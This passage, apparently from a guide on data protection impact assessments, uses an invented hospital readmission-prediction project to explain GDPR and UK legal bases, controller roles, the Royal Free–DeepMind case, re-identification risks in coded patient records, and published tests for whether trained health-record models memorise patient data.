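When a doctor on the wards looks at a patient's score from the model before discharge, the hospital is providing care rather than doing research, and a different exception in Article 9 covers that.

Consent to take part in research is different from consent under the GDPR, though people often confuse them. A patient who signs a study form agrees to take part, which satisfies research ethics and may also satisfy the duty of confidentiality. GDPR consent is one of six legal bases in Article 6, and the hospital can ask for the signature while relying on its public task instead. It usually has good reason to do so, because GDPR consent must be freely given and a patient who depends on the hospital may not feel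 free to refuse. The patient can also withdraw GDPR consent at any time. If the hospital then had to remove that person's influence from a trained model, it might have to retrain the model.

The readmission project asks for neither kind of consent, so it needs another way to address the duty of confidentiality, such as section 251 support. Meeting Articles 6 and 9 is not enough. As the then Information Commissioner wrote in Denham (2018), *Common law duty of confidentiality*, processing is lawful under data protection law only if it also respects any duty of confidence that applies.

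### The research exemption and the UK's 2025 Act

The "research exemption" in Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards, above all that researchers use no more data than necessary. They must also use pseudonymised or anonymous data where the research allows. With these safeguards in place, EU or national law may limit some of people's rights, including the rights to see and correct their data, where exercising them would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Other articles let researchers keep data for longer and refuse some requests for deletion. None of these provisions removes the need for a legal basis or a DPIA.

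The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a new definition of scientific research, which includes commercial work. The definition took effect on 5 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026*. Stephenson Harwood's *Are we moving towards a more permissive UK framework* points out that it brings the text of the law into line with existing recitals and regulatory guidance, so it changes less than it might seem to. DAC Beachcroft's *Technology and data* notes that ICO guidance already lists AI development as a kind of research.

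Other parts of the Act make more practical difference to a hospital:

- *Reuse.* The UK now treats reuse for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, so a controller no longer has to run the compatibility test, according to Browne Jacobson's *DUAA 2025 research opportunities for universities*. The hospital still needs a legal basis for the new use.
- *Telling patients.* A controller that collected data directly from people may skip telling each of them about a new research use if that would take disproportionate effort. Hunton's *UK ICO launches consultation on new guidance* describes this exemption as new. A hospital with 400,000 patients could plausibly use it, but would have to protect patients in other ways, including by publishing the information.
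- *Broad consent.* People can consent to an area of scientific research rather than to one study, as the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* explains.
- *Safeguards.* These now have their own chapter of the UK GDPR, which Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* identifies as Articles 84A to 84D. Researchers may not use the research rules to make decisions about a particular person, except in approved medical research.

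The ICO has revised its criteria for scientific research because organisations wanted more clarity, and consulted on the new text until 5 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). Its draft, *What is research-related processing?* (2026), makes the controller responsible for showing that the processing is necessary for a research purpose. A hospital should therefore attach to the DPIA a study protocol that includes a question, a method and a plan to publish.

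The exemption from telling patients leaves the question of confidentiality open, because patients are unlikely to expect a use of their records that nobody has told them about. The hospital could use the exemption and still put up notices, write to patient groups and explain the project on its website.

### Who is the controller

A contract can call an organisation a processor, but its status depends on what it actually decides. ICO guidance from the time of the Royal Free case listed seven decisions that belong to the controller. DeepMind's clinicians relied on that list in a letter that a journal editor, Kun (2018), in *Editorial DeepMind*, printed in full. The controller decides:

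1. whether to collect the data, and on what legal basis
2. which items to collect
3. what to use them for
4. which people to include
5. whether to disclose the data, and to whom
6. how to respond when people exercise their rights
7. how long to keep the data

A processor may still choose the computer systems, the storage method and the security details.

In the readmission project, the hospital makes most of these decisions and is a controller. The university is a joint controller if it designs the study, chooses the fields and publishes the results, but a processor if it only writes code to the hospital's specification. The company could be a joint controller even though it never sees a record. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2018, in a case about Facebook pages, that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. The company would have helped to decide the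 purpose and means of the training if it specified what the model should predict and from which fields, but not if it simply bought the finished model.

*DPIAs, clinical trials and AI*, by Hayes, Walsh and Muldowney, describes Irish guidelines on clinical trials. Under these guidelines, the sponsor is responsible for the DPIA if it is the sole controller. If the sponsor and the trial site are joint controllers, both are responsible and must agree how to do it. The group that wrote the guidelines had found that disagreements over this paperwork delayed trials.

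Royal Free London's *DPIA Breast Screening Communications* (2025) records roles simply, in two tables. One lists controllers and what they do, and the other lists processors, with columns for security checks and whether a contract is in place. A project to train AI would benefit from another column showing which decisions each organisation makes.

Adding data from other organisations can add controllers. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, the GP trainee Ali (2026) explains that each GP practice in England is the controller of its own patients' records. The hospital would therefore need agreements with the practices before adding GP data. Ali also reports a claim by the charity Medact that analysts at some regional NHS bodies were told to load GP data onto a shared platform without practices' explicit consent, based on vague wording in existing agreements.

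### Justifying each field

The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. A field can be useful without being necessary, so the limit still applies when developers argue, as they often do and often correctly, that more data make a better model. The DPIA should give a reason for including each field and for its level of detail.

| Field | What the university receives | Reason |
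|---|---|---|
| Name, address, NHS number | Nothing; a code links each patient's events | These do not help to predict readmission |
| Date of birth | Age in years at discharge | Age matters, but the exact birthday does not |
| Admission and discharge dates | Days since the patient's first admission | The model needs the intervals, not the calendar dates |
| Postcode | One of five deprivation bands | Local poverty may affect readmission |
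| Diagnoses | Standard codes, with very rare ones grouped | Diagnoses are central to the prediction |
| Ethnicity | A separate file for testing only | Analysts need it to check whether the model works worse for some groups |
| Clinical letters | Nothing at first | Letters may name relatives, and removing every identifier is difficult |

The team can test the developers' argument by training one version of the model with a field and one without, then comparing them on the validation set. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to one who was not. Suppose five years of records give an AUC of 0.738 and ten years give 0.740. With the extra five years, the model would rank about two more pairs correctly out of every 1,000, which is a weak reason to double the length of every patient's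 history.

If two fields carry much the same information, this test will show little difference when either one is removed, even though removing both might do real damage. The team should therefore also remove related fields together. An average can also hide a large benefit to a small group, such as people with a rare blood disorder whose older records matter. Finally, the team needs the extra data to run the comparison, but it can limit this problem by starting with a small sample and the shortest history, and asking for more only if the results justify it.

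### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The dispute over the Royal Free's records concerned all of these questions. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) examines the eight-page agreement that the trust and Google signed in September 2015. The agreement covered alerts for acute kidney injury, but also diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". It had no clause restricting the use of AI. A separate, non-binding memorandum of January 2016 mentioned predicting patients' risk of deterioration, death or readmission.

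Streams, the app DeepMind built, did not use AI. It applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results. According to Royal Free London, a later audit described the formula as a simple decision tree. In its letter in Kun, DeepMind says it developed the product on simulated data, and that machine learning on the trust's records would have needed separate agreements and research approval. The case therefore shows how far a contract can extend beyond the product that the parties describe to the public, but it is not an example of a company training a model on 1.6 million records.

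The data also covered many patients without kidney problems. Powles and Hodson found that DeepMind received records of every admission, discharge and transfer over more than five years. By the trust's figure, kidney injury affected just over one in six inpatients, so Powles and Hodson argued that most of the people in the data had no care relationship that could justify the transfer. DeepMind replied that nobody can predict which patients will develop the condition, and that a doctor treating it needs the patient's history. That is a good argument for a live alert system, which must work for any new patient, but a much weaker one for a test. The Information Commissioner wrote in the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case* that she was not persuaded that testing the app required 1.6 million records.

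The trust's claim of direct care failed for a similar reason. Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, had asked the trust in June 2016 whether sharing so much data was proportionate (National Data Guardian, 2016). In December she objected in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016) that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it. The same reasoning applies to the readmission model, however useful it may later be on the wards.

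The privacy impact assessment came too late to change much. Powles and Hodson say that it began on 8 October 2015, nine days after the agreement, and did not consider the historical records or the patients who would never have the relevant blood test. Data began to move on 18 November. The ICO found that the assessment followed the transfer, which fits these dates if the trust started it before the data moved and finished it afterwards. DeepMind defended the timing in its letter, arguing that the parties must settle the terms of a project before they can assess it. But an assessment that starts after the contract can do little to narrow the contract's terms, and there was no good reason to send the data before the assessment was finished.

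The ICO ruled against the trust under the Data Protection Act 1998, the law in force before the GDPR. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists four things it asked the trust to do: establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would meet its duty of confidence in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment with specific steps on transparency, and commission an audit. The ICO did not fine the trust, which could go on using Streams.

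The ICO also treated DeepMind as a processor. Powles and Hodson had argued that it was probably a joint controller, because it had so much discretion over how to handle the data. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, called DeepMind's involvement largely a distraction, since most of the ICO's criticisms would have applied if the hospital had tested the app by itself. Similar criticisms could therefore apply to a hospital that trains a model with its own staff. DeepMind accepted some of the criticism. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, wrote that the first agreement should have been more detailed and that the company should have publicised the work from the start.

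The law firm Linklaters, which carried out the audit, concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams was lawful. It judged confidentiality partly by whether the disclosure would trouble a reasonable clinician's conscience. Caldicott rejected that test in a letter to the ICO (National Data Guardian, 2018), arguing that confidentiality should be judged by what patients would reasonably expect, and that safety testing was still not direct care. In July 2019 the ICO confirmed that the trust had completed the required actions and said it had no outstanding concerns about how Streams was then using data.

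## Estimating whether patients can be re-identified in the training data

Once the hospital has described its data, it has to assess the risks to patients, including the risk that someone could put names back on the coded histories. A linkage attack can do this without the key. A person who already knows a few facts about a patient searches the file for records that match them. If only one record matches, it probably belongs to that patient. The trained model may also leak information, but that needs separate tests.

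The facts used to re-identify a patient can come from a newspaper, a social media post, another dataset or knowing the patient personally. Dates are especially useful. If each of the 400,000 patients had a single admission, the hospital would discharge about 110 people on an average day. A neighbour who knew one patient's discharge date and age could usually narrow those 110 to one or two. Knowing the patient's home district or a rare diagnosis as well would often be enough to identify the record.

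The model needs each patient's events linked under one code, so a person who recognises one event can read all the others. Someone who knows when a colleague broke a leg might find a psychiatric admission or a terminated pregnancy. The campaign group medConfidential made this point about English GP records in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). Officials had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a pseudonym but left the dates of maternity events unchanged. The group wrote that those dates are almost certainly unique for a woman with three or more births.

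### How often would two mothers share three dates?

The claim is easy to check for the invented hospital. Suppose 4,000 mothers in its records each had three deliveries during the 3,650 days, and assume that every set of three days is equally likely. The number of possible sets is:

3,650 × 3,649 × 3,648 ÷ 6 ≈ 8.1 billion

Dividing by six avoids counting the same three dates in different orders. The 4,000 mothers form about 8 million pairs (4,000 × 3,999 ÷ 2). Each pair has a 1 in 8.1 billion chance of sharing all three dates, so the expected number of matching pairs is 8 million ÷ 8.1 billion, or about 0.001. About one in 1,000 hospitals like this one would have a matching pair.

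Real deliveries do not follow the uniform-dates assumption. Pregnancy takes months, many parents leave two or three years between children, and hospitals schedule planned caesareans on weekdays. A minimum gap of 300 days between births would by itself reduce the possible sets to about 4.7 billion. But even if all these patterns together cut the number of sets tenfold, the expected number of matching pairs would still be only 0.01.

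The hospital planned to give the university the number of days since each patient's first admission instead of calendar dates. This would give these mothers little protection, because anyone who knows the children's birthdays can work out the gaps between them. Under the same assumption, the expected number of pairs with identical gaps is about 1.8, so all but about four of the 4,000 mothers would still be unique.

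Coarser dates do more, as the table shows. It assumes that no mother has two deliveries in the same period.

| What the file shows for each delivery | Possible combinations | Mothers with a unique combination |
|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 8.1 billion | Practically all |
| Month and year | 280,840 | About 99% |
| Quarter and year | 9,880 | About 67% |
| Year only | 120 | Practically none; about 33 mothers share each combination |

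Recording only the year would hide most of these women, but a model cannot learn to predict readmission within 30 days from years alone. Such a project therefore has to accept that many of its records are unique and rely on controlling who can see them.

### k-anonymity and population uniqueness

The usual measure of re-identification risk is k-anonymity. An analyst lists the quasi-identifiers, which are attributes that do not name anyone but that an outsider might know, such as age, sex and district. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 others. The smallest group of matching records determines k, so one patient with a unique combination of values reduces k to 1 for the whole dataset.

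An attacker who knows only that the target is in a group of 20 has a 1 in 20 chance of guessing correctly. *An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing* (2025) uses this probability, one divided by the group size, and counts a person as vulnerable if it exceeds a threshold of 0.05, 0.075 or 0.1. The strictest threshold requires groups of at least 20, and the loosest requires groups of at least 10. Ontario's privacy regulator has used 0.09, or about 1 in 11. These thresholds are conventions, so a hospital that adopts one should explain in its DPIA why it suits the data.

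k-anonymity has two weaknesses for patient histories. If all 20 people in a group have HIV, an attacker learns the target's diagnosis without finding the right record. The method also depends on guessing what outsiders know, and in a ten-year history almost any event could be known to somebody. Treating every event as a quasi-identifier would mean blurring the records until they were of little use for training.

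Uniqueness in the file can also overstate the risk. Suppose a 1% sample of a country's records contains only one 83-year-old man with a particular disease in a particular town. There may be others like him outside the sample, so an attacker who finds a man matching the record cannot be sure it is his. A person is population-unique only if nobody else in the population has the same combination of characteristics.

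The relevant population is everyone the attacker thinks the target could be. A neighbour who knows that someone was treated at the hospital has to consider only its patients, and 80% of them are in the training set. Rare diseases shrink the population further. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) cites a public dataset of brain tumour patients, who are easier to identify because so few people have the condition. Adding patients to a dataset does not protect someone who is unique in the population as well as in the dataset.

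### Estimates and actual attacks

In the most famous estimate of uniqueness, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used US census counts in 2000 to estimate that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of five-digit postal code, sex and full date of birth. Philippe Golle repeated the estimate in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%. Neither matched individual records, and the gap between their results shows how much such an estimate can depend on the data and method.

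In 2019, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye fitted a statistical model to samples of population data to estimate whether a person who looked unique in a sample would be unique in the full population. The model predicted uniqueness well when they tested it on datasets where they knew the full population. They concluded that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

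Such figures may overstate the risk, because an attacker rarely knows 15 facts about someone, all correct and all coded as they are in the file. Hospital records contain mistakes and missing values, so an attacker can miss the right record or match the wrong one. The figures are also averages. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026), which found that a few one-minute timestamps were often enough to single out a student in online learning records, warns that average uniqueness hides differences between people. A woman with three deliveries and a rare cancer is at much higher risk than a man with one hernia repair. A DPIA should therefore report uniqueness for the most exposed groups as well as the average, and not present it as the probability of an attack.

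El Emam, Jonker and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of real re-identification attacks in 2011 and found an average success rate of 26%, or 34% for health data. But most of the attacks involved small datasets, and only two used data de-identified to an existing standard. Only one of those two involved health data. In it, a US team tried to re-identify about 15,000 records that met HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard, and correctly identified two people. This is reassuring about Safe Harbor but is weak evidence about the readmission project, because Safe Harbor removes everything except the year from dates.

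In 2016 Australia's federal health department published linked medical billing records for about 2.9 million people, a 10% sample of the population, after encrypting the identifiers and shifting the dates by up to two weeks. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague reported in 2017 that they had found unique matches for seven well-known people, including members of parliament and a footballer, using public facts such as dates of childbirth and surgery. Because the file was a sample, a unique match did not prove identity. Still, the case shows that small changes to dates may not protect people with distinctive histories.

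Older success rates may also understate the present risk. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of gathering scattered facts and running known attacks. Luc Rocher, who co-wrote the 2019 study, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model* that the richness of NHS records makes them both valuable for AI and very hard to anonymise.

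### Clinical notes

Group sizes are easy to count in a table of ages and codes, but not in a discharge letter. A letter may name the patient, a daughter and an employer in one paragraph. Hospitals use software to find and remove such details. The most important measure of its performance is recall, the share of identifiers it finds.

Redaction tools find most identifiers in patient notes but miss some. In 2017 Dernoncourt and colleagues tested a neural network on notes from a public competition, and it found 97.4% of the identifiers. In 2020 Norgeot and colleagues reported that their program, Philter, missed about 0.1% on notes from the same competition and about 0.5% on notes from the University of California, San Francisco. If a hospital had two million letters with ten identifiers in each, a 0.5% miss rate would leave 100,000 identifiers in the text. Many would be harmless, such as the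 name of a ward, but some would be surnames. The risk is also uneven. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues found that several redaction tools performed differently on names associated with different demographic groups.

Replacing the names the software finds with realistic false ones gives some extra protection, because a reader cannot easily tell which of the remaining names are real ones it missed. The events described in a note can still identify a patient. For example, a note about a vicar who fell from his church roof identifies him to local people even without his name.

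*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a way to test whether patients can be re-identified. A language model simulates an attacker by extracting clues from a clinical summary and ranking the people in a database by how well they fit. The test produces a shortlist that contains the true patient with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. If the shortlist has only three names, the hospital can redact more or withhold the document. The confidence level applies to the simulated attacker, but a real attacker may know more.

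The simplest safeguard for the readmission project is its existing plan to leave letters out unless the coded data prove inadequate.

### Scans and heart traces

Medical images often carry the patient's name in the file header, and sometimes in the picture itself, as on many ultrasound images. Software can usually remove the name from the header, but a head scan also contains the surface of the face, which could also identify the patient.

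Schwarz and colleagues showed in 2019 that face recognition software can identify people from MRI scans of their heads. They rebuilt the faces of 84 volunteers from their scans and compared them with photographs of the same volunteers. The software picked the right person for 70 of them, or 83%. In a later study of 157 volunteers, the team matched 97% of unaltered scans. After the team removed the faces with popular programs, the software could still match between 28% and 38%. Matching a scan against millions of photographs would be harder than matching it against 157, but an attacker who already suspects that a scan belongs to a particular patient needs only one comparison.

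Images without faces can also link a patient's records. Packhäuser and colleagues reported in 2022 that a neural network could tell whether two chest X-rays came from the same person with about 96% accuracy. If one X-ray in a matched pair is in a named file, the other is no longer anonymous.

In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) tested a linkage attack on heart traces from 109 people and reported 85% accuracy in re-identifying them. The method also wrongly matched 15.6% of the people it had no earlier trace for. At that rate, an attacker checking 1,000 such people would get about 156 false matches, so the method would be much less useful in a large hospital's records unless the attacker could narrow the search first. False matches can also cause harm, for example if an employer believes one.

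### The legal test

These estimates matter in law because, under a recital to the GDPR, organisations should consider all the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, directly or indirectly. The relevant factors include cost, time and available technology. For data to be anonymous, the risk of re-identification must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero.

The EDPB's draft, which was open for comment until 30 October 2026 according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), turns this into three questions:

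- *Record isolation.* Does anyone have a unique combination of values in the file?
- *Linkage.* Can someone connect a record to information about the same person elsewhere?
- *Inference.* Can someone use the file to learn something about a particular person that they could not have worked out from general knowledge?

If the answer to all three questions is no, the organisation can treat the data as anonymous. The readmission file fails this test because the mothers' records can be isolated, which is enough on its own. This does not automatically make the file personal data for everyone, but the hospital must examine who could obtain it and what else they might know.

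In this second step, the EDPB warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. A legal ban on re-identification can count if it is effective in practice, but a contract clause is not a legal ban and can only supplement technical protections. An organisation also cannot ignore hackers or rogue employees where they are a realistic threat. If a file mixes identifiable and anonymous records and the organisation does not handle them separately, data protection law covers the whole file. If a few thousand mothers are recognisable, the law could therefore cover all 320,000 histories in the training set.

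An English hospital follows UK guidance, which uses a similar test. The ICO suggests imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person with no special skills or prior knowledge who can use the internet and public records. The UK also has a legal ban that is effective at least on paper, since the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the controller's consent, subject to certain defences.

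### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about coded data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed bank, to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data for Deloitte, which had no key to the codes.

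In *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU agreed with the SRB that coded data are not personal data in every case and for every person. But it held that the duty to inform people about recipients applies when the controller collects the data, and that this duty depends on the controller's ability to identify them, not Deloitte's. The Court sent the rest of the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

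The full judgment, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, sets two conditions for coded data to fall outside the definition of personal data for a recipient. The recipient must be unable to undo the protective measures while it controls the data. The measures must also prevent it from identifying people by other means, including cross-checking with other information. The second condition is harder to meet for medical histories, because a recipient that can look up three birthdays does not need the key to identify a patient.

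The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR. UK courts do not have to follow the ruling, though they may take it into account.

### Why the same file can have two legal statuses

In the readmission project, the company expects only the finished model. Suppose it also asks for a copy of the coded training set to run its own study.

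The file is still personal data for the hospital, which holds the key, even if it is anonymous for the company. The hospital therefore needs a legal basis for sending it and, unless an exemption applies, must tell patients about the possible recipients of their data.

Whether the data are personal for the company depends first on its role. In an EDPB example, a hospital sends coded records to an independent research institute, which chooses its own purposes and never returns the data. The data are then personal for the institute only if the institute itself can identify patients. But if the company is only a processor acting on the hospital's instructions, the hospital's ability to identify patients determines whether the data are personal for both of them. The same would apply to the university if it worked as a processor.

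If the company acts independently, it has to show that it could not realistically identify anyone. It would have a weak case for the training set described here, because its staff could search social media for birthdays and would know which hospital the patients had attended. It would have a much better case if it received only a table with years instead of dates and at least 20 patients in every group.

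Whether the data are personal can also change later. If the company passes the file to an insurer that can match it with claims, the data are personal for the insurer and, because of the transfer, indirectly for the company. A hospital that relies on the company's inability to identify patients should therefore find out where the file might go next and review the assessment as new data and search tools appear.

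### Proposed changes to the definition

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. It would also have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal for some recipients.

The EDPB and the EDPS objected to both ideas. According to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they argued that a definition should say what personal data is "instead of what it is not", and that the Commission should not use secondary rules to decide how far the law extends. A Council draft dropped both ideas in February 2026.

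Member states chose to clarify the test elsewhere in the law. A Council of the EU working paper proposed a new Article 29a, which would move the "means reasonably likely to be used" test from the recitals into the binding text. The article would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on how to judge whether pseudonymisation stops other organisations from identifying people. The Brussels Times reported that the member states' October position contains new wording on both subjects.

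Parliament is still undecided, and Douwe Korff warns that attempts to revive the narrower definition continue, according to Lawgent. Even under the Commission's version, the hospital would still have needed a DPIA, because a hospital that holds the key to the coded records can identify its own patients. The change would mainly have affected companies and universities that receive coded records, by making it easier for them to argue that data protection law does not apply to them.

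## Testing whether the trained model reveals patient records

The company in the readmission project wants only the trained model, but the model may still contain personal data if someone could recover information about individual patients from it. The hospital can test for this and put the results in its DPIA, but they are easy to misread. The hospital could mistake ordinary medical knowledge that the model has learned for leaked records, or miss a leak that exposes only a few patients.

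### What someone could learn from a model

Memorisation does no harm until somebody gets at the details that the model has retained. A DPIA should cover three kinds of attack.

| Attack | How it works | What the patient could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data extraction | Someone gives the model part of a record, or a few facts about a patient, and the model produces more of that record | The secrecy of anything in the record, including diagnoses and names |
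| Membership inference | Someone who has all or part of a patient's record works out from the model's behaviour whether it was in the training data | The secrecy of whatever being in that dataset implies |
| Attribute inference | Someone who knows part of a record uses the model to work out a missing item, such as HIV status | The secrecy of that item |

*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) borrows a strict definition of extraction from research on language models. These models process text as small units called tokens, and some health-record models treat medical codes the same way. A sequence is extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when it is given the preceding tokens from the training data and picks the most likely token at each step.

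The readmission model outputs a single probability, so nobody can make it write out a patient's history. Membership inference is still possible, because models often make slightly more confident predictions for records from their training data. Attribute inference is also possible. Someone who knows that a patient was readmitted and knows most of their record could enter the record with and without a particular diagnosis and see which version gives the higher probability.

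How much membership reveals about a person depends on whose records are in the training data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so membership reveals that diagnosis. Membership in the readmission dataset would reveal only that a person had been a patient at this hospital within a ten-year period, which would matter much more if this were a psychiatric hospital.

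### Why a correct prediction is not proof of memorisation

A model that correctly predicts a patient's diagnosis may have inferred it from general medical knowledge rather than memorised the record. For example, it could infer diabetes from regular blood sugar tests and a prescription for metformin. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between inference and memorisation with tuberculosis. A model should suspect tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. If it suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain, and that patient had tuberculosis in the training data, memorisation is a more likely explanation.

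Most cases are less clear than these two, so a tester needs a comparison group of held-out patients, whose records the model never saw in training. The useful measure is the difference between the groups:

excess disclosure = disclosure rate for training patients − disclosure rate for held-out patients

If the model correctly produces a diagnosis for 16% of training patients and 16% of held-out patients, being in the training data has made no measurable difference on average. The two groups must be similar for this comparison to be valid. If the held-out patients come from another hospital or a later year, a gap between the two rates may only reflect differences in their records.

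A correct guess based on general patterns can still hurt someone, for example if an employer uses a model to guess who is pregnant. People who were never in the training data face the same risk, and the DPIA should treat it as a risk of how people use the model.

### Six tests on a model of coded records

Tonekaboni and colleagues designed their tests for foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained on sequences of medical codes. They tried the tests on EHRMamba2, which can continue a patient's history code by code or turn it into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the history. Its training data came from MIMIC-IV, a collection of Boston hospital records that is de-identified to the US HIPAA standard and available to researchers on application. The tests assume an attacker who can send the model prompts but cannot access the model file.

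Two of the tests examine what the model generates. In the first, the team took 3,000 patients from the training data and prompted the model with no information, with a patient's age, or with the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the patient's record. They then measured how far the next 100 generated codes were from the real ones, allowing for similar drugs and for events at the wrong time. Longer prompts brought the output closer to the real history. But the closest matches were short histories full of common laboratory tests, mostly with normal results, so a close match did not reliably indicate harm.

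The second test looks for sensitive diagnoses. The team removed directly related codes from each prompt, generated many continuations, and flagged the prompt if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of its continuations. The table also gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Type of diagnosis | AUC from age alone | AUC from 50 codes | Prompts flagged with 50 codes | Flags that were correct |
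|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.548 | 0.742 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.751 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0.604 | 0.724 | 202 | 72% |

Prompting with age alone produced no flags. The improvement with 50 codes might come from memorisation or from the extra clinical information, and these figures cannot show which because they include no held-out comparison. Individual cases are also debatable. One flagged prompt contained a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model suggested HIV, which Tonekaboni and colleagues accept as sound reasoning. Another described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who left the emergency department soon after arriving. The model produced alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, and they counted this as a failure because they saw no relevant clue in the prompt. However, falls are a common reason for a doctor to ask about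 drinking, and 31% is barely over the threshold.

The two embedding tests found little evidence that the embeddings reveal patient information. A second model, trained to predict sensitive diagnoses from the embeddings, had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57. A membership inference test on 10,000 records found no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and other patients.

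The last two tests try to separate risk to individuals from what the model has learned about the population. In the perturbation test, the team changed only the patient's age in the prompt. If a small change makes the sensitive diagnosis disappear, the model may have memorized one person's record. In the team's examples of hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the model still predicted the diagnosis at similar ages, which suggests it had learned a general pattern.

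The team checked this method on a toy model with a planted secret, in which any sequence beginning with the digits 0 and 1 led to a rare 9. Changing the first digit reduced the share of outputs containing a 9 from 100% to about 2.5%, so the test can detect memorisation that depends on the item the tester changes. But it could miss memorisation triggered by a patient's unusual run of codes, since changing the age might then make no difference.

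The subgroup test focuses on people who are easier to identify. The team prompted the model with an age and a code that appeared only once in the training data. Two codes led to worrying predictions, but those codes, for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, already reveal the kind of condition the test was looking for. The sensitive-diagnosis test produced no flags among patients over 85, which is only mildly reassuring because few of them had the diagnoses in question.

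### Adding control groups

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) used stronger controls on the same data source. They trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on the coded histories of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and compared these patients with held-out ones. They tested three saved versions of the model: one from early in training, the one that performed best on held-out data, and the final one after four days.

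The reconstruction test used 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients with long records. The model filled in tokens 401 to 500 from varying amounts of earlier history. More history improved accuracy for both groups. With 320 to 400 tokens of history, the two later versions were only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate on training patients than on held-out patients.

The disclosure test used depression. For each of 300 training and 300 held-out patients with the diagnosis, the team found the shortest opening stretch of the record that was unique to that patient, and generated 20 continuations from it. They then repeated this with patients who had no depression code, matched on the length of the prompt and roughly on the length of the record. These are the results for the best-performing version:

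| Patients | Continuations with depression, training | Continuations with depression, held-out |
|---|---|---|
| With a depression diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Without one | 11.0% | 12.0% |

Depression appears more often for the patients who really had it, but the gap is nearly the same in the training and held-out columns, so the model was using general clues. A tester who looked only at the training column might report a leak.

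This result does not rule out a leak. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between training and held-out patients with depression ran from −2.6 to +1.6 percentage points, so a small average excess is possible. The team also generated at most 1,000 new tokens. About a third of the patients with depression in the training data had their first depression code after position 1,000 in the record, and for many of them the continuation would have stopped before reaching it.

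The cleverest control is a canary, a random item that testers plant in the training data. Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model after adding a label, A or B, to the end of every patient's history at random. Nothing in a patient's care can predict the label, so a model that recovers it more often than chance must have retained something about that patient's record. If the model gives the correct label a probability π, compared with the other label, the patient's memorisation score is:

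μ = 2π − 1

A score of 1 means certainty about the right label, 0 means no preference, and −1 means certainty about the wrong label. The table shows how well the model recovered the labels overall.

| Model | AUC for training patients | AUC for held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, early | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Full model, best | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Full model, final | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Model trained on 1,000 patients for too long | 1.000 | 0.500 |

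The last row is a positive control. The team deliberately made a model that would memorise its training data, and the test detected the memorisation, so the full model's low scores are not due to a test that can't detect it. A similar model in the paper on synthetic records also reproduced its training patients' clinical histories almost perfectly when given enough context.

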